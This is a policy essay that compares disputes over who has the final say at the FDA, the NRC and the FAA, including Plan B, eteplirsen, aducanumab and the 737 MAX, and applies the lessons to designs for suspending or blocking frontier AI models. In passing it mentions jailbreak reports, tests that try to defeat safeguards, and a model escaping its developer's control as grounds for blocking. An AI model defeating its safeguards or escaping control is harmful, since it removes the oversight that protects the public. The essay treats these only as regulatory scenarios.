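| Plan B One-Step, 2011 | Sale without prescription at any age | Health secretary | Refusal for girls under 17 |
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Refusal | Director of the FDA's drug centre | Approval |
| Aducanumab, 2021 | Advisers doubted it worked; staff disagreed with one another | Senior officials at the drug centre | Approval |
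| COVID-19 vaccines, 2025 | Approval for everyone aged 12 and over | Director of the FDA's vaccine centre | Approval for a narrower group |
| Flood and earthquake rule, 2019 | Reactors must prepare for updated hazards | NRC commissioners, three to two | No such requirement |
| Boeing 737 MAX rudder cables | More protection from engine debris | FAA managers | Boeing's design stood |

### Plan B: a secretary overrules the commissioner

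Federal law gives the health secretary the power to approve drugs, which the secretary normally delegates to the FDA's commissioner. The commissioner delegates most decisions to the directors of the agency's centres, who rely on teams of physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists. Each official can take a decision back from the one below.

In December 2011, US Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive. Women aged 17 and over could already buy it without a prescription, and its maker wanted to remove the age limit. Scientists at the FDA's drug centre concluded that younger teenagers could use the pill safely and understood its purpose. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed with them, but Sebelius sent her a memorandum directing her to refuse the maker's request (*Statement from FDA Commissioner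 Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step*, 2011).

In 2011, Health and Human Services Secretary Sebelius overruled the FDA and denied over-the-counter sales of the morning-after pill Plan B to girls under 17. She thought the company's two studies, one of how people used the pill and one of whether they understood the label, had too little data on girls 16 and younger (SCVNews, *HHS Secretary on Denial of Over-the-Counter Morning-After Pill for Girls Under 17*, 2011). According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *HHS overrules expanded availability of Plan B*, no health secretary had overruled the FDA before.

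In April 2013, federal judge Edward Korman called the refusal politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction. The agency approved sale to people of any age that June, 18 months after Sebelius's order. Hamburg had published the scientists' conclusion on the day she carried out Sebelius's order, which probably made the refusal harder to defend.

### Eteplirsen: a centre director overrules the reviewers

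Eteplirsen treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which muscles lack a protein called dystrophin. Its maker, Sarepta, sought accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease because it changes a marker, such as a protein level, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Neither Congress nor the FDA has defined "reasonably likely", so whoever interprets the phrase has a lot of power over approvals.

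Sarepta's main trial had 12 patients. In a later study, treatment raised dystrophin by about 0.3% of the normal level. Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, believed patients would need roughly 10%, according to BioPharma Dive. His review team unanimously recommended rejecting the drug. Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, thought even small increases could help. She argued that regulators worry too much about approving a useless drug and too little about rejecting one that works.

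In April 2016 an advisory committee voted seven to six against accelerated approval. Three of the six members in favour represented patients or consumers. The HHS inspector general's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) gives the count as eight to six. But an endnote explains that the official tally was eight to five and that one member had pressed "no" by mistake, so the corrected count is also seven to six.

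FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) contains an unusually frank account of how Woodcock prevailed. The agency's acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, wrote it after Unger appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf. Woodcock told Borio's board that she had leaned towards approval since 2014 and had tried to persuade the reviewers. On 4 May 2016, before the reviewers had finished even their draft reviews, she told them she intended to approve the drug. When she circulated her reasoning in July, three people commented, and only one challenged her findings. Unger and another reviewer said they saw no point in arguing.

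Borio feared that Woodcock's early involvement had discouraged scientific debate, which is roughly the effect Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. At least two reviewers had left or were leaving the agency. One was the lead reviewer, Ronald Farkas, who quit, according to Lincoln Daily News.

Woodcock also argued for approval on the grounds that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and would otherwise run out of money to study eteplirsen and similar drugs. That may have been true, and it mattered to patients who had no other treatment. But the reviewers had no special expertise in Sarepta's finances, and the legal test concerned the drug's effect. The head of an AI regulator could be similarly tempted to approve a model because its developer needs the revenue.

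Borio's board could judge only whether Woodcock had followed the proper procedure. It found that she had heard Unger's arguments and considered the evidence, so it didn't recommend sending the case back to her. Borio personally thought the data were inadequate, and the board urged Califf to examine the science himself or convene a panel of experts. Califf deferred to Woodcock instead. BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) reports that he said a political appointee shouldn't be "delving into individual product decisions".

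Califf's restraint protected the drug centre from politics, but it also meant that nobody above Woodcock decided whether she was right. Unger had warned Califf of a precedent that would let approval rest on a centre director's opinion alone, according to CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency*. Woodcock was an expert too, a physician with 30 years at the agency who considered herself better than her staff at judging drugs for very rare diseases.

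The confirmatory trial should have ended in 2021, but HHS OIG reported in January 2025 that Sarepta still hadn't completed it. By then the FDA had approved three similar drugs based on the same marker. A reviewer of one of these drugs doubted that the evidence met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a confirmatory trial of two of the three had missed its main goal. *The Regulatory Repercussions of Approving Muscular Dystrophy Medications*, a review article, calls for further reform to limit spending on unproven treatments and to make companies finish such trials promptly.

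### Aducanumab: asking advisers a different question

Biogen first sought ordinary approval for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, based on two identical trials. It had stopped both early because the drug seemed unlikely to work, but the final data from one showed slower mental decline. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers four questions.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
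| Does the positive trial, by itself, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support it? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Can the positive trial serve as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug reduces amyloid plaques in the brain? | 5 | 0 | 6 |

In June 2021, FDA officials granted accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on the grounds that removing amyloid plaques was reasonably likely to help patients. They had never asked their advisory committee about accelerated approval. Three of the advisers resigned in protest. Because officials choose the questions, they can consult a committee and then rely on an argument that its members never voted on.

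The agency's own staff disagreed too. The statistical reviewer opposed any approval, while the clinical lead wanted full approval. The centre's director and two other senior officials chose a middle option, accelerated approval, and cited the lack of other treatments. A law that gave the decision to "technical staff" would not have settled whose view should prevail.

The FDA kept poor records of its dealings with Biogen. Its file documents 13 meetings with the company, five of them between July 2019 and July 2020, but congressional investigators counted at least 40 in that year. In 2022 Medicare limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in certain clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended the confirmatory trial. The FDA has since given full approval to two other drugs that clear the same plaques, one of them after a further trial confirmed a benefit. The officials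 may therefore have been right about the marker, even if their evidence for aducanumab was weak.

Consensus didn't guarantee a good result either. The inspector general also examined a drug meant to prevent premature birth. By the third round of review, every reviewer supported approval, and the FDA approved the drug in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the maker refused to withdraw it. The FDA removed it in 2023, only after a second advisory committee voted 14 to 1 against it.

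Congress created a council of senior FDA officials in 2022 to make accelerated approvals more consistent. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services recommended that the FDA define in advance which applications must go to the council, but the FDA refused. The inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented on 18 May 2026. FDA officials therefore still have wide discretion over whether to seek a second opinion from the council.

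### COVID-19 vaccines: a stricter superior

In May 2025 the FDA's reviewers recommended approving Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine for everyone aged 12 and over. Vinay Prasad, who had become director of the vaccine centre that month, overruled them. In memoranda that the agency published that summer, he argued that the disease had become less dangerous for healthy people and that the vaccine's uncertain benefits might no longer outweigh rare side effects. The FDA approved the vaccine only for people aged 65 and over and for people aged 12 to 64 with a condition that put them at higher risk. In August it put similar limits on other COVID-19 vaccines.

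As a centre director, Prasad had the same authority to overrule his reviewers as Woodcock had. But Califf had deferred to Woodcock partly because she was a career official. Prasad joined from a university under a new administration and overruled the staff within two weeks of starting. A rule that leaves decisions to the centre director protects the judgement of career staff only if the director is usually one of them.

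### How the NRC divides its powers

The NRC has five commissioners, and the president names one of them as chair. Under a 1980 reorganisation plan that followed the Three Mile Island accident, the commission as a whole makes policy, writes rules and decides contested cases. The chair manages the agency, prepares its budget and takes charge in an emergency at a plant. Staff inspect reactors, handle most licences and send the commissioners written recommendations. The commissioners usually vote in writing, and the NRC publishes their votes and reasons.

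The chair can still do a lot without a vote. In October 2010 Gregory Jaczko, then the NRC's chair, used budget guidance to make staff start closing their review of Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada. The NRC's inspector general found in 2011 that he had told some of his fellow commissioners more than others about his plans. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to resume the review. A multi-member AI regulator could have the same problem if its chair alone controlled the budget and decided what the testers worked on.

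### The vote on flood and earthquake hazards

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down after losing power for cooling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then ordered American plants to keep extra pumps and generators for extreme events. It also had them recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods. Many plants had relied on decades-old estimates.

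In December 2016 the staff sent the commissioners a final rule that would have required plants to show they could cope with the recalculated hazards as well as the original ones. On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. Three Republicans formed the majority, and a Democrat and an independent voted against.

The majority argued that a general requirement wasn't necessary for adequate protection, because the NRC was already reviewing the new hazards plant by plant and could order changes where it found a problem. Commissioner Jeff Baran replied that the agency was letting plants prepare for outdated hazards even though it knew the current ones. The weaker rule took effect that September.

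No American reactor has since faced a flood or earthquake that would show who was right, and perhaps none will for decades. This may be the most instructive of these disputes for an AI regulator, because a decision about a very unlikely catastrophe can look successful for years whether or not it was sound. Publishing the votes didn't change the result, but it lets outsiders read what the staff proposed, who rejected it and why.

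### What the 2025 executive order changed

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He blamed the agency's caution for the small number of reactors built in recent decades, which is a fair concern, since delay also does harm. The order requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within a year. To enforce those deadlines, it calls for caps on the hourly fees the agency can recover from applicants, so the agency loses income if a review takes too long.

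The order also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, with help from the White House budget office and the administration's cost-cutting team. At least 20 officials were to draft the new rules. The agency had to reconsider the model it uses to estimate harm from low doses of radiation, a question its scientists and commissioners had previously handled. The order called for staff cuts overall but allowed growth in reactor licensing, and it reduced the agency's independent committee of reactor safety experts to the minimum the law requires.

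Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause, which the *Slaughter* ruling now appears to allow. The commission still votes and the staff write the safety evaluations, but the White House has far more influence over how long the staff may take and who can overrule them. A short deadline can weaken technical staff even if no one overrules them, because they have to sign or object before they finish checking.

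### The 737 MAX: when the company's employees do the checking

The FAA issues the certificate that lets an aircraft fly passengers, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees check much of the design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing.

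The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but key FAA engineers didn't know how much it had changed. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

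In the most detailed investigation, published in September 2020, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee found that some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing later admitted in a criminal case that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline crews needed.

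Boeing's concealment doesn't fully explain the FAA's decisions on the 737 MAX. FAA specialists wanted the rudder cables better protected against debris from a burst engine, but FAA managers sided with Boeing, which objected that a redesign would be impractical. In December 2018, after the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to a fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere had done so.

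These failures need different remedies. More authority for the FAA's engineers might have changed the decision on the rudder cables, but they still wouldn't have known about MCAS. An AI regulator would have a similar gap in knowledge if developers ran the tests and government engineers saw only the results.

Congress reformed the delegation system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and those employees can talk to FAA staff directly. The law lets the FAA penalise managers who interfere with these employees' work. Before delegating the checks on a critical system, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

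In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because the company still influenced these employees' pay. The FAA also had its own inspectors issue the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX from 2019 until September 2025, when it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternating weeks. An AI regulator would do better to delegate testing gradually, as a company shows it can handle the work, than to delegate most of it at the start.

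### How far the comparison extends to AI

One documented case is enough to prove that a particular way of controlling a decision is possible. A secretary can direct a refusal, a director can signal the answer she wants before the analysis is finished, and officials can leave the crucial question off an advisory committee's agenda. The cases can't show how often any of these people get a decision wrong, because every case became known through conflict or disaster.

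An invented example shows how misleading such a selection can be. Suppose superiors overrule their staff in 50 of 1,000 decisions, and ten of those 50 turn out badly. They agree with the staff in the other 950, and 95 of those turn out badly. The failure rate is 20% for overrulings and 10% for agreements. But a writer who picks the four most notorious overrulings will find that all four failed, and will miss the 95 bad decisions on which superiors and staff agreed.

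The inspector general's drug study has the same problem. It found serious concerns in three of 24 approvals, but investigators had picked ten of the 24 because interviewees considered them troubling, and drew only the other 14 at random. If all three problem drugs were among the ten, the random group had none, but finding none in a sample of 14 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in five.

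The technologies also differ from AI in ways that affect who should have the last word.

| Technology | Main evidence of safety | Time before approval | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Trials that compare patients with and without the drug | Years of trials, then usually 6 to 12 months of review | Hundreds |
| Reactors | Engineering analysis, component tests and estimated accident rates | Up to 18 months of review under the 2025 order | Dozens of designers and operators |
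| Large airliners | Flight tests and calculated failure rates | About five years for the 737 MAX | Mainly Boeing and Airbus |
| Frontier models | Tests of dangerous abilities and attempts to defeat safeguards | Up to 30 days of early access in the voluntary US plan | A handful |

Unger and Woodcock disagreed about what 0.3% of normal dystrophin meant, but they agreed that a laboratory had measured it properly. AI testers often can't agree even on whether a measurement is sound. A model that fails to break into a network may be incapable of it, or the testers may not have found the right instructions. When the evidence is weaker, a political head can more easily reject the staff's advice, and it is harder to prove later that the head was wrong.

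An internal appeal that lasted two months would be useful for disputes about standards but too slow for an emergency order. Unger's appeal took about two months, from July to September 2016, and Califf could still act before the drug went on sale. Anthropic, by contrast, released Fable 5 and took it offline within four days.

AI is closest to aviation in having few companies. A regulator with hundreds of applicants can refuse one without much effect on the industry, but the FAA depends on Boeing for information and knows that grounding the company's main model will disrupt airlines across the country. The FDA is also in a stronger position because a firm can't market a drug until the agency agrees. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, points out that AI has no equivalent requirement. But the institute also cites an estimate that companies'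 fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and warns that this gives the industry leverage over the agency.

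## What are the arguments for each candidate?

Disputes at older regulators have been about both blocking and approving products. Kathleen Sebelius kept a contraceptive from teenagers although the FDA's scientists said they could use it safely, and Janet Woodcock approved a muscular dystrophy drug that her reviewers considered unproven. An AI regulator can likewise allow the release of a dangerous model or block a safe one. It may block a safe model by mistake or to punish a company whose owner has annoyed the government. People who disagree about who should hold authority often also disagree about whether to fear dangerous releases or wrongful blocks more.

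### Guarding against one error invites the other

Suppose that each official who judges a model is wrong one time in five, whether the model is dangerous or safe, and that officials make mistakes independently.

| Decision rule | Share of dangerous models released | Share of safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two officials, and either can block | 4% | 36% |
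| Two officials, and both must agree to block | 36% | 4% |
| Three-member board, by majority | About 10% | About 10% |

If two officials each err 20% of the time, independently, and either can block a launch, 4% of dangerous models get out because both officials are wrong. But a safe model needs both officials to be right, so 36% of safe models stay off the market. If a block requires both signatures, 36% of dangerous models get out and 4% of safe models are blocked. The board makes both kinds of error less often than a single official.

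The best rule depends on how much harm a dangerous release does compared with a wrongful block. If five of 100 models are dangerous, letting either official block a model would result in 0.32 fewer dangerous releases than the board would allow, but about 24 more safe models would be blocked. That is better than the board only if a dangerous release does more than 76 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block costs $100 million, the average dangerous release would have to cost more than $7.6 billion. That is plausible for a frontier model, but the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe starts much lower, at $1 billion.

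Adding people helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Three board members who read the same flawed test report are no better than one. Adding people helps even less against deliberate abuse, because the officials aren't making random errors. If a president who wants to punish a company can dismiss everyone who has to sign the order, requiring more signatures may do little except delay it.

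### Accountability and speed

Elena Kagan made the best-known modern argument for political control in *Presidential Administration* (2001), which she wrote as a law professor after working in Bill Clinton's White House. She argued that voters can't follow what hundreds of agencies do, but they know who the president is and can hold that person responsible. A president can also set priorities across departments and act faster than a committee. Several senior officials helped stop Fable 5, and by Kagan's reasoning, which of them pushed hardest matters less because voters can blame or credit Trump.

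This arrangement also has support from outside the president's allies. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, and that defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of its term, which would have given the power to Trump's appointees.

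Elections are a blunt way to control such a power, because voters judge a president on everything at once and a president in a second term can't run again. Voters also can't punish what they don't see, and Commerce doesn't publish letters like the one it sent Anthropic. Kagan conceded part of this, writing that hidden control leaves a president freer to favour narrow interests. So her argument is strongest for orders that the head issues in public, with reasons.

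She also thought presidents should stay out of formal proceedings in which an agency judges a particular party. Suspending one company's model looks much more like such a proceeding than like writing a general rule. Her argument therefore gives good support for letting a political head decide how much risk the public should bear, but weaker support for letting the same head decide whether Anthropic's latest model exceeds that level. She did not think Congress had to give presidents this control, either. She accepted in 2001 that Congress could create independent agencies, and as a justice she joined the dissent in *Slaughter*.

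Accountability also deters one of the two errors more than the other. A president would probably lose support over a disaster, but blocking a critic's model might please the president's supporters.

### Commitment beyond the next election

Politicians find it hard to keep promises that no longer suit them. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that a government can make a long-term policy believable by giving control of it to people the next government can't easily redirect.

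A developer may invest in security only if it expects the rule requiring it to last. In an invented example, a developer can spend $200 million now on security that will save it $350 million later if the rule is still in force. If the developer is 90% sure the rule will last, the expected saving is $315 million, so it spends the money. If it thinks the next administration is as likely as not to drop the rule, the expected saving falls to $175 million, so it waits, even though the rule and the penalties are the same. The developer breaks even when the rule has a 57% chance of surviving.

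Majone argues in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) that politicians who want people to believe a commitment should appoint officials whose priorities differ from their own. So a president who wants rapid model releases would reassure a nervous public more by appointing cautious regulators than by appointing enthusiasts. A board with members from both parties can also resist favouritism, because someone from the other party sees the file and can object in public.

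*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a regulator along these lines. In its American edition, the government's AI testers would leave the Commerce Department and become an independent agency, the US AI Security Institute. The president would nominate commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Fees from regulated companies would fund the agency. A separate AI Security Board, staffed by experts, would define the thresholds for licences and could order a dangerous model shut down.

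Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Companies building applications on a licensed model would also need one, as would data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A data centre at that limit would have to run continuously for just over three years to reach 10^25 operations, so the agency would have to license many sites that are of little use for training frontier models. Its specialists might spend much of their time on companies that pose no serious danger.

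A second edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written for governments in general, proposes tougher penalties. If a developer broke certain prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw the developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally.

Since *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the commissioners at will, so the American version would lack the independence it is meant to provide. Senate confirmation and published votes would still make interference more visible, but developers would have much less reason to expect a rule to outlast an election. ControlAI accepts that Congress might keep the institute in Commerce, move it to Energy or Homeland Security, or set up a coordinating body like the committee that reviews foreign takeovers. It advises against putting the institute in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal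 limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with US developers.

The democratic objection would remain even if the Court reversed itself. Majone thought insulated bodies were suited to problems where a better policy can benefit everyone, but not to deciding who gains at whose expense. ControlAI would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. A board that decided when a model had crossed that threshold could end a large company's main business and deny the public whatever benefits the model offered. The board's defenders can reply that Congress would have chosen the ban and left only its application to experts. But "general tasks" is vague enough that the experts would still make much of the choice.

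### What experts know, and what they can't settle

As a federal appeals judge, Stephen Breyer heard a case about a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. Most of the site was already clean, and one company was fighting a demand for another $9.3 million to burn the remaining contaminated soil. No children played there because the site was a swamp, but if they had, they could already have eaten small amounts of dirt on 70 days a year without significant harm. Burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days.

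In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed a small group of career civil servants with authority across several agencies, enough prestige to be heard and some protection from politics. He argued that public alarm, reactive laws and uncertain science lead regulators to spend heavily on tiny risks while neglecting larger ones. The group would compare risks and move money and attention to where they could save the most lives.

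Continuity strengthens the argument for career staff when the rules cover frontier models. An engineer who has tested a developer's last six models can notice that a safeguard has weakened, or that the company has changed how it answers a question, while even an able new secretary can't. Staff who stay through several administrations also remember which tests produced false alarms.

But Breyer blamed specialists as well as politicians. He thought agency experts suffered from "tunnel vision", pursuing their own goal past the point where it did any good, and he wanted people with wide experience to supervise them. His book therefore supports giving authority to a panel of senior generalists more than to the engineers who run the tests.

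Testers can find out how many untrained people complete a dangerous task with a model's help, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether that number justifies blocking the model and losing its benefits. They may disagree among themselves, as the FDA's staff did over aducanumab. They may also lean towards blocking, because they would be blamed for a disaster but receive little blame for a delayed cure, or towards leniency if they hope to work for a developer.

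Supporters of technical staff can accept all this and argue for a narrower role. If Congress set the acceptable level of risk, the staff would only have to decide whether a model exceeded it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, however, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing outside verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because capabilities and good practice will keep changing. That is a fair argument about testing methods, but it is less persuasive about the acceptable level of risk, which changes only when people's values or the models' benefits change.

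### Dividing the power

In *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), Neal Katyal argued that when Congress fails to restrain a president, the executive branch can be organised so that its parts restrain one another. He recommended overlapping responsibilities, protected civil servants, mandatory review by other agencies, reports to Congress and a neutral official to settle disputes between departments.

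Commerce acted alone against Fable 5. If State, Defense and Energy had been required to approve the letter, one of them might have asked why a model should go offline for finding flaws that weaker models could also find, or might have had better evidence than Lutnick did. Either way, someone outside his office would have had to examine the reasoning.

Officials who share a power can also share the blame, so nobody feels responsible for the outcome. They also take longer to act, which is dangerous if a model is already helping attackers. Letting one official suspend a model briefly, but requiring several to extend the suspension, would reduce this delay, but the president could still dismiss all the officials.

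Judges are the exception, and Anthropic's draft bill relies on them. Baker Botts explains that a model could be blocked only if the danger were foreseeable, near-term and the result of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce and a judge must both agree before anyone blocks a model, so in the earlier table's terms, the draft guards well against wrongful blocking but poorly against wrongful release.

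### When the head wants a dangerous model released

In the first imagined dispute, testers conclude that an unreleased model gives people without laboratory training serious help towards making a biological weapon. The political head has read the finding and still wants the model released. The head could have legitimate reasons, since the same model speeds up vaccine research and its developer is losing ground to a Chinese rival.

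"The head" means the secretary of commerce under the FRONTIER Act, a majority of commissioners in the EU, the chief of the supervising agency in Mark Thomas's design for an industry body, and California's governor under the SB 1047 pattern.

Both tables assume that Trahan's November revision keeps the July procedure for emergency orders, because the reported changes concern state law, incident reports and audits. When her office released the summary, it promised the full bill text, according to Targeted News Service, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found that none had appeared.

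| Design | Who acts first | Who can overrule | If nobody acts | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The verifier, which must refer an imminent risk to the secretary | The secretary, by issuing no order | The developer can release the model | Federal and state attorneys general, but only over reporting and verification breaches |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | The verifier, and state officials if their own laws are stricter | The secretary, but only on the federal order | The developer can release the model | The same officials, and states under their stricter laws |
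| EU AI Act | AI Office testers or the scientific panel | The Commission, by taking no decision | The developer can release the model | Member states or the European Parliament, with poor prospects |
| Industry SRO | The SRO's testers, who refuse to pass the model | The supervisor, on appeal or by changing the rule | The model stays off the market | The developer if it loses; the SRO only if the statute allows it |
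| SB 1047 pattern | The Attorney General, who asks a judge to block the release | The judge, but not the governor | The developer can release the model | The Attorney General |

The July FRONTIER Act would give the secretary some credible arguments for not acting. Under the U.S. House text, help with a biological weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it isn't publicly available. The definition also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The secretary could argue that published papers already provide the same information. The testers would answer that the model can explain to a beginner why an experiment has failed, which the papers don't do. A court probably wouldn't settle this dispute, because the secretary has no duty to issue an order.

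Congress wouldn't automatically hear about the refusal either, because it receives copies of orders, and a refusal to act produces no order. Trahan's office also lists a six-monthly report, but it covers only how the secretary has used the power. State attorneys general who had opted in might see the verifier's referral, and they could publicise the danger or look for a reporting breach.

Stricter state laws would help only if a state had passed one in time. For instance, a state might require a more demanding audit before release and sue a developer that skipped it. If no state had passed a stricter law, the states would be in the same position as under the July text.

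In the EU, the AI Office's engineers could establish the facts better than any other testers in the table, because the Commission can compel access. The engineers would then need commissioners to act on their findings. If the Commission failed to act, the EU treaties would let member states and the Parliament sue it, but only after calling on it to act and waiting two months. Such a case would be hard to win because Article 93 gives the Commission wide discretion, and a dangerous model could stay on sale during the two-month wait.

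Only the SRO's testers could keep the model off the market on their own. The head could still reverse them if the developer appealed, and the developer wouldn't challenge a ruling in its favour, so only the SRO would be left to contest it. A statute could plausibly let the SRO sue its supervisor, since American stock exchanges, which are also SROs, persuaded a court in 2020 to strike down an SEC experiment with their fees. Without that right, the SRO's best remaining option would be to publish the finding.

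Under an arrangement like SB 1047's, the expert board would play no part in the dispute, because it approves general rules and guidance and doesn't judge individual models. The bill would have prohibited releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce the prohibition. But California would have had no testers of its own, so the finding that a model posed such a risk would have had to come from an auditor, a federal laboratory or an employee of the developer.

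Lieu's Kill Switch Act is meant to stop dangerous systems, but it would do little when testers find the danger before release. According to Broadband Breakfast, the act covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and systems that companies offer to others.

### When the head wants to silence a critic

In the second dispute, a developer's chief executive has spent months criticising the government. The company's newest model is already on the market. The head wants it suspended because of an anonymous report of a jailbreak that the testers can't reproduce.

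| Design | Who acts first | Who can overrule | If nobody acts | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The secretary, with a provisional order | A judge | The model stays available | The developer, at first only on constitutional grounds |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | The secretary, in the same way | A judge | The model stays available | The developer, on the same terms |
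| EU AI Act | The Commission, on a case its staff prepare | The EU's courts | The model stays available | The developer, but the order normally stands meanwhile |
| Industry SRO | The supervisor, with a suspension | A federal court | The model stays available | The developer |
| SB 1047 pattern | The Attorney General, who must ask a judge | The judge, before any order takes effect | The model stays available | The Attorney General first, then either side on appeal |

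Inaction protects the critic in every design, whereas it has the opposite effect in most of the first dispute. The designs differ mainly in how long a bad order lasts before someone outside the head's control examines it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop the model on the first day, even if the under secretary disagreed. A company that had criticized the government could go to court at once and claim that the order punished its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York official had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its advocacy. The critic could therefore reach a judge sooner than a politically silent company with an equally good case on the evidence. But it would have to show that its criticism had motivated the order, and a secretary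 who cited a jailbreak would have at least a plausible safety reason.

The act's paperwork requirements would help the developer. Trahan's office notes that the secretary must rescind an order once the developer meets its stated conditions. An anonymous report that testers can't reproduce would also probably seem weak at the hearing. Still, a suspension of several weeks could permanently drive away customers, even if the developer wins the hearing. Under the November revision, a hostile state attorney general would also have stricter local laws to use against the developer.

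A European commissioner with a grudge would normally need the support of 13 colleagues from other countries, and often from other parties, which makes a personal vendetta difficult. This requirement offers less protection to a company that most of the Commission dislikes, especially because the conditions for a recall are loose.

Thomas's SRO couldn't prevent the supervisor from suspending the model, but the SRO's testers could safely say in public that they had failed to reproduce the jailbreak. If the model were still unreleased, the SRO might make things worse for the critic, because rival developers would help choose its board and might welcome a few more weeks of tests.

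The SB 1047 pattern protects the critic best, since a judge would see the evidence before the model went offline. It also does fairly well in the first dispute, provided the Attorney General learns of the danger and is willing to sue. Much of that strength depends on the Attorney General being elected, as California's is. If Congress copied the design nationally, the president could dismiss the U.S. Attorney General for refusing to sue the critic, although a judge could still reject that weak case. The president could also dismiss the Attorney General, or any other federal official, for suing over the dangerous model.
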